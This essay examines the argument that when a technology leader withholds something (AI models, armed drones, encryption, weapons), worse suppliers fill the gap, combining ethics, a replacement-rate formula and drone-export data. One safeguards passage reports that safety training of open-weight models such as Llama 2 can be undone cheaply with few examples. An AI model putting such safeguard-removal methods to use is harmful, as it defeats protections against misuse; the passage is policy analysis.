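# When a technology leader holds back: who fills the gap, and with what values

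## What a withholding decision is and what it leaves open

A state or company that leads in a technology makes a *withholding decision* when it chooses not to build, use or supply that technology, or to do so only on conditions. Governments and firms have faced this choice over biological weapons, armed drones, strong encryption, research on embryonic stem cells and, since about 2018, artificial intelligence (AI). Some held back on moral grounds, others because they feared misuse or wanted to keep a rival weak.

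A standard objection to such decisions is the *vacuum argument*, that others with worse values would take the actor's place, so it should not hold back. Judging this objection requires distinguishing the kinds of gap a refusal can leave.

Most of the technologies in dispute are *dual-use*, meaning they have both civilian and military uses, or both protective and harmful ones. For example, software that finds security flaws helps both the engineers who repair them and the intruders who exploit them, so withholding it keeps it from both groups.

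### Five kinds of withholding

| What the actor declines to do | Example |
|---|---|
| Build | The United States ended its offensive biological weapons programme in 1969. |
| Use | In 2022 the United States renounced destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles, having shot down a satellite of its own in 2008. |
| Sell | In the 2010s the United States turned down friendly governments that asked to buy its armed drones. |
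| Publish or release | In 2019 the AI company OpenAI held back the largest version of its language model GPT-2 for most of the year. |
| Supply without conditions | In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic offered its model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, for cybersecurity work. |

The kinds of withholding differ in what they leave for others to take. A state that never builds a weapon has no blueprint for a spy to copy, but a company that trains an AI model without releasing it has a model that can be stolen. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) warn that thieves could remove a stolen model's protections and would face none of the legal or commercial pressures that restrain its developer. As of December 2025, they knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of this kind.

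For AI models, there is no sharp line between the last two rows of the table. Bengio and colleagues list seven levels of access. At the first, outsiders cannot interact with the model at all. At the next three, they can use it through an application, through a programming interface, or through an interface that also lets customers retrain it. At the last three, people can download the model, at first alone, then with its code and data under a restrictive licence, and finally with no restrictions. A developer can stop at any level or move through them over time. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, calls GPT-2 the canonical case of using time as a policy instrument, since OpenAI released larger versions in stages. He describes the hosted levels as "structured access", in which the developer mediates every use and so can monitor customers and cut them off.

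### Restraint and denial

Everything in the table is *voluntary restraint*, meaning that an actor who could have gone ahead chose not to. In *denial*, by contrast, a government forbids its firms to supply a rival, even if the firms are eager to sell. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* notes that the United States and its allies restrict exports of advanced chips to hold back China's progress in AI. American companies still use the same chips. A state that denies a technology to a rival has not accepted any limit on itself, and the rival has little reason to see the refusal as an example to follow.

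In April 2026, Anthropic chose to withhold Mythos Preview. On 12 June, the US Department of Commerce ordered it to suspend access to two newer models it had since released, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside" the country, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Anthropic blocked everyone, including Americans, to be sure of complying, according to a Cato Institute commentary. The government lifted the order on 30 June.

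It makes little difference to customers who made the decision, because they still want the product and can look for another seller, build a substitute or go without. Denial also does not settle what the next supplier may do. After the June order, Axios's *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) observed that the United States now had the power and the will to stop a model from spreading, but no clear answer on who should decide or on what evidence. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* made a similar complaint from the firms' side, that there are few limits on how far the state may intervene and companies cannot know in advance what form an intervention will take.

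### A supply gap and a missing rule

The word "vacuum" covers two conditions that people often confuse. A *supply gap* is demand left unmet when a supplier withdraws. Another seller, called a *replacement supplier*, can fill it with goods. A *governance vacuum*, which goods do not fill, exists when a technology is available or soon will be and no rule binds those who supply or use it.

Norland, an invented country, leads the world in software that lets one operator steer a swarm of several hundred small drones. It declines to export the software, which ten foreign armies had hoped to buy.

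Suppose nobody else can write such software for five years, but every interested state, including Norland and the ten buyers, has signed a treaty requiring a person to approve each strike by a swarm. The armies go without the software, so there is a supply gap. There is no governance vacuum, because any foreign firm that catches up in the sixth year will sell into a market that already has a rule.

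In a different version of the case, firms in three other countries already sell swarm software as good as Norland's, and no treaty, law or industry code limits how anyone may use it. All ten armies sign contracts elsewhere within months. Norland's refusal leaves no lasting demand unmet, but there is still no rule on how the software may be used, and there would be none if Norland reversed its decision. Norland could require human approval of strikes in its own contracts, but that would bind only its own customers, and a customer who disliked the clause could go to one of the other three sellers.

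A supply gap and a governance vacuum can also coincide, as they would if Norland alone had the software and nobody had yet written a rule. Somebody would still have to sell such software to end the supply gap. Ending the governance vacuum requires a rule that others accept, and whoever makes it need not be a seller.

Kim (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum*, uses "governance vacuum" only to mean a lack of rules. She published the paper on 3 April, days before Anthropic announced its decision, so she was not responding to a withdrawal. She describes a plentiful supply of AI, with industry producing nearly 90 percent of the notable models released in 2024, but finds that a public framework is lacking. The US state funded the early internet and designed its protocols, and it kept some control over these foundations after private firms moved in. In contrast, private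 laboratories built the foundations of today's AI before governments had asked how to govern it.

Her remedy does not require governments to become suppliers. When genetically modified crops arrived in the 1990s, she argues, governments decided which organisms could enter the food system, how to assess the risks, and who had to demonstrate safety, without matching the industry's research or owning its products. If she is right, an actor can shape the rules for a technology without selling it, a possibility the vacuum argument tends to leave out. One weakness in the parallel with AI is that a regulator can keep a seed out of the shops, but anyone with a copy of an AI model can send it across a border in minutes.

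### Lead time, open weights and safeguards

How long a supply gap can last depends on the leader's *lead time*, the time between when the leader gets a capability and when others do. A single number may not fully describe lead time. For AI, Bengio and colleagues report that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the best downloadable models on prominent benchmarks.

Commey shows why a single figure can mislead. Withholding delays only those actors who lack another route to a comparable capability. Some actors have many routes: they can develop their own version, steal the original, buy access through an intermediary, or train a model on the original's outputs (distillation). His model assigns each route a constant chance of success per unit of time, called its rate. If the routes are independent, their rates add up, and the expected wait is one divided by the total. For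 example, a route with a rate of 0.5 a year takes two years on average and one with a rate of 0.25 takes four, so an actor pursuing both waits about 16 months on average.

In Commey's baseline, sophisticated attackers obtain a substitute at a total rate of 0.95 a year, and scattered defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain free software, at a rate of 0.70. The expected waits are about 1.05 and 1.43 years. Two years into a refusal, the probability of having a substitute would be about 85 percent for attackers and 75 percent for defenders, so the refusal would have delayed defenders more. These rates are assumptions chosen to illustrate the mechanism, and Commey does not conclude that release is better. Releasing a model to everyone gives casual wrongdoers, who have almost no other route, nearly the full capability, and that alone can make withholding the better choice.

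A release to everyone is usually an *open-weight model*. The weights are the numerical parameters a model learns in training, which determine its output. When a developer publishes them, anyone can download, run and modify the model, and the developer cannot withdraw it. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which stops many casual users, but a determined person will find a copy elsewhere. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats misuse of such models as a shared international concern for this reason. A company can reverse its decision to withhold a model at any time, but once a competitor publishes comparable weights, that capability is permanently available to everyone. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) records that Anthropic and OpenAI favour closed models at the frontier, while Meta and the chip maker Nvidia favour open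 weights.

*Safeguards* are measures that limit the misuse of a model. Developers filter inputs and outputs, monitor customers, control who gets access, and train models to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic used a simple safeguard in Fable 5, the version of its strongest model that it released to the public in June 2026. A weaker model answered queries that touched on risky topics, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*.

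A safeguard of that sort works only while the developer runs the model. Once people have the weights, they can remove the filters and train away the refusals at little cost. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites one team that undid the safety training of Meta's large Llama 2 model for under $200 of computing, and another that needed roughly a hundred examples. Researchers have also removed protections from a closed model through its developer's retraining interface, but the developer of a closed model can repair such a weakness for every user at once. A replacement supplier's product may therefore match the withheld one in capability but differ a good deal in how much misuse it permits.

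### From one actor's decision to a shared norm

A *restraint norm* is a shared expectation that actors of a certain kind should not build, use, sell or release something. It need not be a law. This definition adapts a standard one from political science. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) describes a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity.

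Because norms are shared, a leader does not create one just by holding back, even if it publicizes its reasons. Finnemore (2017), in *Cybersecurity and the Concept of Norms*, gives the example of commercial cyber espionage. The United States spoke out against it for some time, but a norm began to form only when China, Britain and other members of the G20 signed on. She also distinguishes norms from principles. A principle, such as "information ought to be free", states a goal but leaves open who must do what, while a norm specifies the actors and the conduct expected of them, so that others can hold them to it.

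Norms are hard to observe directly, but we can infer them from what governments feel they must justify. Finnemore and Sikkink give the example of the United States, which went on using land mines in Korea and kept explaining why it had to. It would have had no need to justify itself if it had not recognised an emerging norm against them. By this test, a norm can exist even while an important state breaks it. Equally, several actors may all hold back, each for its own reasons, without sharing a norm.

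When commentators on Anthropic's April 2026 decision wrote of a "governance gap", they mostly meant this absence. Just Security described a legal gap, in which the company decided alone, no regulator could have required the decision, and no government could have stopped a general release. The European Union's AI Act did oblige developers to reduce serious risks, but it did not specify by how much, and its enforcement powers were not due to begin until August. California's law required developers to disclose what their models could do, but it did not empower anyone to halt a release.

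*After Mythos*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, identified the gap as the lack of independent oversight before release. It called the decision "responsible, yet ultimately voluntary" and said little would compel the next developer to do the same. *Glasswing exposed a governance gap*, an Effective Altruism Forum post named after Anthropic's programme for the selected organisations, raised a problem specific to conditional access. Somebody has to choose who gets access, and Anthropic chose without agreed criteria or an outside body to answer to. These complaints differ, but they all concern a missing rule rather than customers' lack of access.

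Anthropic stated in a footnote to the model's *System Card* (2026) that its safety policy had not required it to hold the model back. The company remained free to choose otherwise, and on 9 June it released Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, to the general public (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI also made a voluntary commitment to independent evaluators for powerful models, and Americans for Responsible Innovation urged the federal government to turn such promises into enforceable safeguards.

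## The argument that holding back hands the field to others

If a leader holds back but nothing obliges the next supplier to do the same, the leader may only be giving its place to somebody worse. Politicians have voiced this worry mostly about weapons. In July 2002, Prime Minister Tony Blair defended British arms exports by saying that if they ended, the result would be that "someone else supplies the arms that we supply" (quoted from *The Mirror* in Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will*). After Hong Kong police fired British-made tear gas at peaceful protesters in 2014, Foreign Secretary Philip Hammond called the gas's origin "a rather immaterial point", since the police could have bought it from the United States.

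In *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, the philosopher James Christensen discusses Hammond's remark and calls this kind of defence the *inconsequence argument*, the claim that a sale is permissible if it leaves the victims no worse off than they would have been without it. The vacuum argument is the stronger claim that refusing to sell would leave them worse off. If sound, it could make selling a duty, whereas the inconsequence argument can at most show that a sale is permissible.

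### The five premises

Written out in full, the vacuum argument has five premises:

1. If the leader withholds a technology, others will supply it.
2. Those others hold different and worse values.
3. The difference in values changes what happens.
4. By taking part, the leader would keep the others out or improve the outcome.
5. The gain outweighs the costs of taking part.

Premise 1 is false if nobody else can make the product, if those who can also refuse, or if customers go without. It is partly false if others replace only some of what the leader withheld. A similar idea was once central to the advice of the career organisation 80,000 Hours. On this reasoning, a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations adds fewer than 100 saved lives, because somebody else would probably have taken the job. Todd (2015), in *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)*,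 reduced the weight the organisation gave to this reasoning, partly because employers who lose a skilled candidate often find no suitable substitute and leave the post empty. Kuhn, in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, adds that some firms hire every qualified person they can find, so a person who joins them displaces nobody. The leader in a new technology is like the skilled candidate, at least at first, because few others can do what it does.

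Premise 2 depends on who the replacement would be. Hammond's example supports it poorly, because if American gas would have replaced British gas, a British refusal would have passed the trade to a close ally with much the same declared values. Carnegie Council's *Should America Stop Selling Weapons to Human Rights Violators* (2012) gives a better example for the argument, in which Russia or China would take over the United States' autocratic customers.

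A supplier with worse values may still sell a product that does no more damage. Tear gas, for example, works the same way whoever makes it. Premise 3 holds only if the seller's values affect what it does, such as which customers it accepts, what conditions it attaches, what safeguards it builds in, or when it cuts a customer off. The leader's product may also be better, and a better product can do more harm in the wrong hands. Christensen's *Weapons, Security, & Oppression* makes this point about American arms, whose quality can help a regime oppress its people more effectively than a rival's weapons would.

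Premise 4 is in tension with premise 1. A supplier that hopes to improve a customer's behaviour needs leverage. The World Peace Foundation's *Towards a world with a greatly reduced arms trade* defines this as coercive power between governments, used to decide whether a deal happens or on what terms. A government can resist such pressure if it can easily walk away from the deal, so the easier it is to buy the product elsewhere, the more plausible premise 1 becomes and the less leverage the leader has. A leader whose product is much better than its rivals' has more leverage, but then the rivals cannot fully replace it. The two premises fit together best when a customer could change suppliers but would find it difficult.

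Another defense of premise 4 does not require leverage over the customer. Christensen notes that Russia and China can spend their revenue from arms sales on their own arsenals, so a democracy that takes a sale from them limits their military growth. This defense works only if the democracy's sale replaces theirs, because the rival stays in the market if the customer buys from both.

The downsides in premise 5 include harm from the leader's own product and any loss of standing to ask others for restraint. Supplying the technology may also do some good. *Arming the Outlaws* (Christensen, 2019) examines the argument that even oppressive or aggressive states can have legitimate security interests, which imported weapons may serve. Premise 5 also fails if the leader could get the same gain with fewer downsides, for example by negotiating rules for a technology it does not sell.

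The argument needs all five premises. If each were 80 percent likely and independent of the others, the chance that all five were true would be only about 33 percent. But the premises are not independent, as the tension over leverage shows, and most of them can be partly true, so a calculation that allows for degrees is more useful.

### The break-even replacement rate

Let *h* be the harm done by each unit the leader supplies, and *H* the harm done by each unit from a replacement supplier. Let *r* be the *replacement rate*, the share of the withheld supply that others provide because the leader withheld it. Supplying *N* units does *Nh* of harm, and withholding them leads to *NrH* of harm. *N* cancels out, so withholding reduces harm when *rH* is less than *h*, or when *r* is less than *h/H*.

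Take Norland again, the invented country that could sell drone-swarm software to ten armies. Norland requires a person to approve every strike, so suppose each of its sales would lead to 3 units of harm, and each sale by a less careful rival would lead to 6. If Norland sells to all ten armies, the harm is 30. If it refuses and four of them buy from the rival instead, the harm is 24, so refusing was better. If six buy from the rival, the harm is 36 and refusing was worse. The break-even point is half the armies buying from the rival.

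| Harm per unit from the replacement, compared with the leader's | Withholding reduces harm if others replace |
|---|---|
| The same | less than 100% |
| 1.25 times | less than 80% |
| 2 times | less than 50% |
| 4 times | less than 25% |
| 10 times | less than 10% |

The more harm a replacement supplier's product does per unit, the smaller the share of the gap it has to fill before the leader's refusal increases total harm. If its product does no more harm per unit than the leader's, a refusal can increase harm only if others end up supplying more than the leader would have. If they don't, critics can at most call the refusal futile.

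Supply that would have existed anyway does not count in *r*. Suppose Norland's rival was always going to sell to eight other armies. Those sales do 48 units of harm whether or not Norland sells, so they don't affect the comparison. Counting them can reverse the verdict. If the rival makes twelve sales after Norland withdraws, only four of them go to armies that had wanted Norland's software. Dividing all twelve by the ten sales Norland gave up would put replacement at 120 percent. The true rate is 40 percent, and Norland was right to refuse. This mistake is especially easy to make in a growing market, where a rival's sales would have risen anyway.

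Even when a rival's sale replaces the leader's, it may displace another sale. Todd (2012) calls this the "iteration effect" when writing about careers. Whoever takes a job that someone else declined leaves a different job open, another person fills that one, and so on. Similarly, if Norland's rival has only enough engineers to serve eight customers, it can take on four of Norland's only by turning away four of its own. These four sales replace Norland's, but the total number of armies with the software has not risen.

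The formula also leaves out the effect of competition on price. Christensen argues that an extra seller pushes prices down, so a regime gets more weapons for its money. When a leader withdraws, prices may rise and its rivals may sell less, even to their existing customers. Christensen concedes that lower prices would also reduce what oppressive exporters earn, which is a reason for the leader to stay in the market.

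Delay is harder to account for. Suppose a replacement does twice as much harm per unit as the leader's supply, provides nothing for three years, and then provides everything the leader would have. Over five years it replaces 40 percent of the withheld supply, so withholding reduces harm. Over ten years it replaces 70 percent, so withholding increases harm. The result therefore depends on the period measured. It also depends on whether anybody uses the three years to write a rule or build a defence, which may lower *H* before the replacement arrives.

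A refusal can also set a precedent. In the case where six armies turn to the rival, Norland's refusal seems to have made things worse, because it leads to 36 units of harm and selling would have led to 30. But if the refusal also persuades the rival to drop two of the eight sales it had already planned, it prevents 12 units of harm. The total attributable to the refusal is then 24, which makes refusing the better choice. The refusal could instead add to the harm if the rival saw it as a chance to expand. Both effects are hard to measure, but leaving them out amounts to assuming they are zero.

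### Responsibility for what others do

In this calculation, harm by the leader counts as the same kind of thing as harm by a rival. Philosophers have disagreed since at least the 1970s about whether that is right. The best-known example comes from Bernard Williams in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973).

George, a chemist with a new doctorate, poor health and small children, cannot find work. An older colleague offers to get him a post in a laboratory that does research on chemical and biological weapons. George objects to such weapons. The colleague replies that if George refuses, the laboratory will still exist and the job will go to another young chemist, who has no such scruples and would probably push the research forward with more zeal. The colleague admits that his alarm about this other man is part of why he wants to help George.

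In the formula, *r* is 100 percent and *H* is greater than *h*. Williams says that a utilitarian, who judges acts by how much they add to overall happiness, must therefore tell George to accept. He traces this to a wider doctrine he calls *negative responsibility*, which holds that people are as responsible for what they allow or fail to prevent as for what they do themselves. On this view, whether George or somebody else causes the harm makes no difference in itself.

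MacAskill (2014), in *Replaceability, career choice, and making a difference*, applies similar reasoning to people who take lucrative but morally controversial jobs to give money away. He argues that somebody else would have done the work and would probably have given away less. A post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog objects that the argument has no moral limit and could justify working for the Nazis, as long as one did the job worse than the next candidate would.

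Williams thinks the utilitarian answer is wrong in George's case, mainly because people build their lives around *commitments*, such as a cause or a hatred of killing. A utilitarian counts George's opposition to these weapons as one source of satisfaction among many, and thinks he should drop it whenever, given other people's plans, doing so would produce more satisfaction overall. Williams calls this an attack on George's integrity in the most literal sense, because it separates him from the convictions his actions come from.

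Williams also denies that a person who refuses makes the replacement act. In his second example, a soldier, Pedro, is about to shoot twenty captives, and his captain offers to free nineteen if a visitor, Jim, will shoot one. If Jim refuses and Pedro shoots, Jim could have prevented nineteen of the deaths, but he has not made Pedro do anything, because Pedro has intentions of his own. A rival arms exporter likewise chooses to sell, and a leader's refusal only gives it the opportunity. Williams does not think this settles every case, though. He supposes that the utilitarian is probably right that Jim should shoot, with nineteen lives at stake.

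It is unclear how well this defence suits a government or a company. A person can build a life around opposing chemical weapons, but a government acts on behalf of millions of people who may disagree about them, and the people its refusal endangers may live elsewhere. The appeal to integrity seems stronger for an engineer who refuses to work on a weapon than for a ministry deciding whether to export it. An institution therefore has more need than an individual to show that its refusal will do some good.

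In *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, the British philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975) tries to show that consequentialists, who judge acts only by their outcomes, can reject the excuse that someone else will do the job anyway. His examples include a weapons scientist much like George and British arms sales to South Africa under apartheid. He observes that if the excuse worked for them, it would also work for a hired killer or a police torturer, since somebody will always take those jobs. But he doesn't think people should resist the excuse by valuing their own clean hands. He calls that attitude the "Solzhenitsyn principle", after the novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who said that lies may come into the world, but not through him. Glover objects that other people will probably suffer as a result. He argues that we may admire the character of someone who lives by the principle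 and still think that it sometimes leads to the wrong decision.

Williams had anticipated the charge that a refusal like Jim's is squeamish and self-indulgent. He answered that Jim's reluctance expresses a judgement that shooting would be wrong, and that calling it squeamish does not show that the judgement is mistaken. *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence* returns to the charge and discusses someone who says that others will no doubt do the evil, but at least he will not. Williams's disagreement with Glover is about whether George's opposition to the weapons gives him a reason to refuse beyond anything the refusal achieves.

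Glover answers that the weapons scientist's excuse ignores side effects. The scientist could do useful research elsewhere, while his replacement may have no interest in doing so. Taking the job lends the work some respectability among colleagues who value his opinion, whereas refusing on principle slightly improves the moral climate of his profession and lets him campaign against such research without looking like a hypocrite. If he accepts and deliberately works slowly, he has to keep up a pretence every day, and that habit may spread to the rest of his life. Glover admits that these effects will not always be enough, and that an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might do more good by taking the job.

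George's obscurity matters to Williams's treatment of the case as well. Williams accepts that people copy what others do, but thinks this cannot change the answer for George, whose role is not public enough. A state or company that leads in a technology does have a sufficiently public role, because its rivals, customers and regulators watch what it does. The side effects that both philosophers think small for an unknown chemist could therefore be a leader's most important consideration, but they need not favour refusal. Williams points out that people follow precedents in situations that differ from the original. A careful supplier's decision to sell may therefore encourage a careless supplier to do the same, and a refusal that makes sense for a rich country may be a poor guide for a threatened one.

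### Complicity and the sale of arms

Consequences matter less if a supplier is doing wrong simply by helping. Christensen argues that a state which arms a regime that kills or tortures its own citizens becomes complicit in those crimes. He gives the example of Uzbekistan, which received large quantities of American weapons after the attacks of September 2001. The US State Department itself reported in 2006 that torture there was systematic. According to Christensen, such sales contribute to the harm in four ways:

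- They give the security forces tools for violence.
- They strengthen the state against dissidents.
- They strengthen it against outsiders who might intervene.
- They signal that foreign cooperation does not depend on respect for rights.

A rival's weapons would do the first three about as well, but a Russian sale would not signal to the Uzbek government that Washington will overlook torture. So even if a rival replaced all the weapons, part of the American contribution would be missing.

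However, people who reject consequentialism do not always dismiss the inconsequence argument. Christensen points out that many of them would allow Jim to shoot, partly because the captive would have died anyway. They would not allow him to kill somebody in a neighbouring village whom the soldiers had no plan to harm, even to save the same number of lives.

The philosopher Victor Tadros changes the case so that the soldier means to kill only one villager and will give Jim some jellybeans if Jim kills the villager instead. The villager is no worse off, yet it seems clearly wrong for Jim to accept. Christensen thinks most arms exporters differ from Jim, because they want the money and need not intend that anyone use the weapons on innocent people. He still suspects that exporters exploit the victims, since they profit by making it easier to harm them, whereas a funeral director profits from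 other people's misfortune by easing it.

A leader that sells to keep out a worse supplier is closer to Jim in the original case, provided premise 4 is true and the leader's presence reduces the harm. If premise 4 is false, the only reason left to sell is the revenue, and the jellybeans are the better comparison.

Christensen's practical objection is that sellers seldom know enough to use the argument. They would need to know how much other suppliers could deliver, when, and at what price, and whether those suppliers might also refuse a licence. Customers usually choose a seller for a reason, such as quality or price, so Christensen thinks officials should presume that a sale makes a difference until they have evidence that it does not. In 2015, the year after Hammond's remark, Britain licensed a firm to sell Hong Kong unlimited amounts of tear gas and other crowd-control equipment. Because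 the government did not know how much it had allowed the firm to sell, it could not plausibly claim to know that the sales changed nothing.

Christensen adds that the harm one government does is not always a substitute for the harm another would do. When a government invites an oppressive regime to an arms fair, the regime's victims may reasonably take this as a sign that the government cares little about them. Several governments can make such offers at once, and each one adds to the insult. This is a gap in the inconsequence argument, but it does little to weaken the stronger vacuum argument. Christensen says the insult is not decisive, and most victims would presumably prefer it to a refusal that put much worse weapons in the hands of the police.

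### When every supplier uses the argument

Suppose three countries can make the same weapon and each would prefer that nobody sold it. Each expects the other two to sell and concludes that its own refusal would achieve nothing, so all three sell. Each was right about the others, but only because the others reasoned the same way.

The replacement rate is 100 percent if one country holds back alone and zero if all three do, since there is no fourth supplier. The break-even calculation can be correct for each country and still lead to an outcome that none of them wanted. Premise 2 also looks weaker when all three rely on it. Each may sincerely believe that the other two have worse values, but by any single standard they cannot all be right.

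Kagan (2011) explains why cases of this general kind are awkward for consequentialists. Critics usually accuse them of permitting harm to someone for the sake of a better result, and they can answer that the result is better. They cannot give this answer when each person's contribution seems to make no difference, because the overall result is bad, yet their theory appears unable to condemn any of the acts that produced it.

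Glover does not think it helps to give the common response, "What if everyone did that?" Following the philosopher David Lyons, he argues that the act has to be described fully, including the fact that somebody else would otherwise do it, and that the question then has the same answer as asking what difference one's own act makes. Leaving out what others will do can lead to dangerous conclusions. A state in a balance of deterrence might decide to disarm because the world would be better if every state did, and then be destroyed because it was the only one that did.

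Glover has a better answer for suppliers who say their share is too small to matter. He imagines 100 bandits raiding a village where 100 people each have a lunch of 100 beans. Every bandit takes one bean from each plate instead of stealing one whole plate. No villager would notice the loss of a single bean, but all the plates end up empty. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the damage to each villager, which adds up to one whole lunch. The same reasoning applies to a country that provides 1 percent of a regime's weapons. It does not answer a supplier who says somebody else would have provided the same 1 percent, because a bandit who held back would save no beans if another bandit were waiting to take them.

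Glover thinks a lone refusal can be worthwhile if it sets off a *spiral*, in which each act makes the next more likely. In a run on a currency, every person who sells makes others more anxious to sell. Restraint might spread in a similar way if each refusal made it easier for the next supplier to refuse. Glover warns that nobody can reliably say where a spiral begins or how fast it will grow, so a leader that counts on starting one is taking a risk. The size of the risk depends partly on whether its rivals would rather sell while everyone else holds back or have all suppliers hold back. Game theorists set out this kind of choice in payoff tables.

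Suppliers can also try to agree on a rule. The Carnegie Council reports that Hillary Clinton, then US secretary of state, and others called for a global arms trade treaty partly because Russia or China might take over American customers. A treaty that bound all the capable suppliers would lower the replacement rate for all of them. But Christensen argues that a state that sells to a regime while waiting for others to stop gives up its chance of persuading them, and can hardly impose economic penalties on them for a trade it takes part in.

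## How much of the gap others fill: drones, encryption and stem cells

The vacuum argument's first premise is that others will supply what a leader withholds. Researchers have at least partly tested this by counting what other suppliers did after three American decisions. The United States refused to sell armed drones to most foreign buyers in the 2010s, limited exports of strong encryption in the 1990s, and restricted federal money for research on human embryonic stem cells in 2001. Foreign suppliers were active in all three fields, but the replacement rate should include only their activity in response to the American decision, which is harder to determine.

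### How a missile rule came to cover drones

The United States and six other countries set up the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles able to carry nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. It is an informal arrangement, not a treaty. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025), its 35 members agree on export guidelines and apply them through their own laws. The strictest guidelines cover Category I, which includes any missile or drone that can carry at least 500 kilograms over at least 300 kilometres. Members should apply "a strong presumption to deny" such exports and approve them only rarely.

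The regime exempts manned aircraft but not drones, because in 1987 drones looked more like missiles. Majalla's *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global*, an article by the political scientists Michael Horowitz, Joshua Schwartz and Matthew Fuhrmann, explains that militaries then used drones mainly for very short surveillance flights or for one-way missions to test the accuracy of missiles. The later American Predator and Reaper drones stay in the air for hours, fire missiles and fly home, but the regime covered them too because it set its limits by range and payload.

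The presumption allowed exceptions. The United States exported Category I drones to Britain, France, Germany and Italy, all members of the regime, and attached conditions. Under a 2015 policy, buyers had to obey international humanitarian and human rights law and could not use the drones for unlawful surveillance or for unlawful force against their own people. At one point even France needed American permission to deploy its armed Reapers.

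Washington turned down Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Jordan. The Washington Institute (2025), a think tank that wanted more exports, blames the refusals on a strict reading of the regime. DroneXL (2026), a trade publication, also criticises the refusals, but concedes that Washington should not be comfortable arming some of these governments and that the Saudi-led air war in Yemen gave weight to the case for restraint.

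### What China and Turkey sold instead

China does not belong to the regime, but it agreed in 1992 to follow the guidelines. It says its export drones fall just short of Category I, although the Congressional Research Service notes reports to the contrary. Turkey is a member, but its best-selling drone, the Bayraktar TB2, carries far less than 500 kilograms. Both countries could therefore sell to customers Washington had refused, without openly rejecting the guidelines.

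DroneXL and *States operating armed MALE drones* (2026), a country-by-country list kept by the British campaign group Drone Wars, record most of what five Arab buyers did next. The Akinci in the table is a heavier drone from Baykar, which also makes the TB2. The MQ-9B is the newest version of the Reaper.

| Buyer | From China | From Turkey | From the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | CH-4s and Wing Loongs, ordered in 2014 | Akincis, ordered in 2023 | Talks in 2025 on 100 or more MQ-9s |
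| UAE | Wing Loongs, from 2015 | TB2s by 2022, Akincis by 2025 | Sale approved in 2020, then stalled |
| Jordan | Six CH-4Bs, 2016 | None known | None known |
| Qatar | None known | Six TB2s, ordered in 2018 | Eight MQ-9Bs, agreed in 2025 |
| Kuwait | None known | TB2s, ordered in 2023 | None known |

All five found a seller, but the drones they bought were not always good. Jordan was unhappy with its Chinese drones, put them up for sale within a few years and has reportedly retired them. Iraq received between four and eight CH-4s in 2015, and a US military report suggested in 2019 that crashes and maintenance problems had left it with only one in working order. Counting purchases therefore overstates how much military capability China replaced.

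Turkey soon outsold China. The *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, lists 633 transfers of military drones between 1995 and September 2023. From the start of 2018, Turkey, China and the United States made 69 sales of armed drones to 40 countries. Turkey made about 45 of those sales (65 percent), China about 18 (26 percent) and the United States about 6 (8 percent). Drone Wars counts 24 countries that have acquired their first armed drones from Turkey since the start of 2021.

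### Which governments bought

In *Who's prone to drone?* (2022), the most careful statistical study of buyers, Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann assembled data on which countries pursued armed drones and which obtained them in each year from 1994 to 2019. They tested whether a country's form of government, the security threats it faced and its desire for status helped predict either outcome.

From 1994 to 2010, a country's form of government had no significant effect on whether it pursued or obtained armed drones. From 2011 to 2019, non-democracies were significantly more likely to do both. The authors attribute the change to China's entry into the export market, which made drones easier to obtain, mainly for non-democracies.

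According to ThePrint's *China has become a major exporter of armed drones*, only the United States, Britain and Israel had armed drones before 2011, and 18 more countries obtained them by the end of 2019. Eleven of the 18 bought from China, and nine of those eleven were non-democracies at the time. The United States exported armed drones only to France in those years. Overall, non-democracies were more than four times as likely as democracies to pursue armed drones and more than eight times as likely to acquire them.

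These two multiples suggest that supply explains only part of the difference between democracies and non-democracies. If the multiples are comparable, non-democracies tried about four times as often as democracies and succeeded about twice as often when they tried. The higher success rate fits the paper's account well. The higher rate of trying could partly reflect supply, since governments are more likely to seek what somebody will sell them, but it could also reflect weaker demand in democracies. Germany agreed to buy armed drones only in 2022, after a long public debate about the ethics of using them, and the Dutch parliament voted to arm its Reapers the same year, after Russia invaded Ukraine.

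The exact size of the effect is uncertain for two reasons. There were only eighteen acquisitions, so a few different decisions would have changed the multiple considerably. The 2011 cut-off also coincides with the Arab uprisings and the wars that followed in Libya, Syria and Yemen, which gave several authoritarian governments new reasons to want drones. The authors allowed for security threats, but comparing two periods cannot fully separate the effect of China's arrival from the effects of other changes at about the same time.

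The study also measures the effect of China's entry, not of American refusals. China would have opened the market to non-democracies even if the United States had been selling freely to its democratic allies. According to the study, the refusals left those allies at a disadvantage. For buyers such as India, nobody filled the gap for a long time. India spent years seeking armed American drones and trying to build its own, and signed a contract only in October 2024, with delivery expected in 2029.

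DroneXL writes that restraint "only works as policy if the customer goes without", and that every state on its list of Arab customers found a seller. But the list includes only states that bought drones, so it could not have included one that went without.

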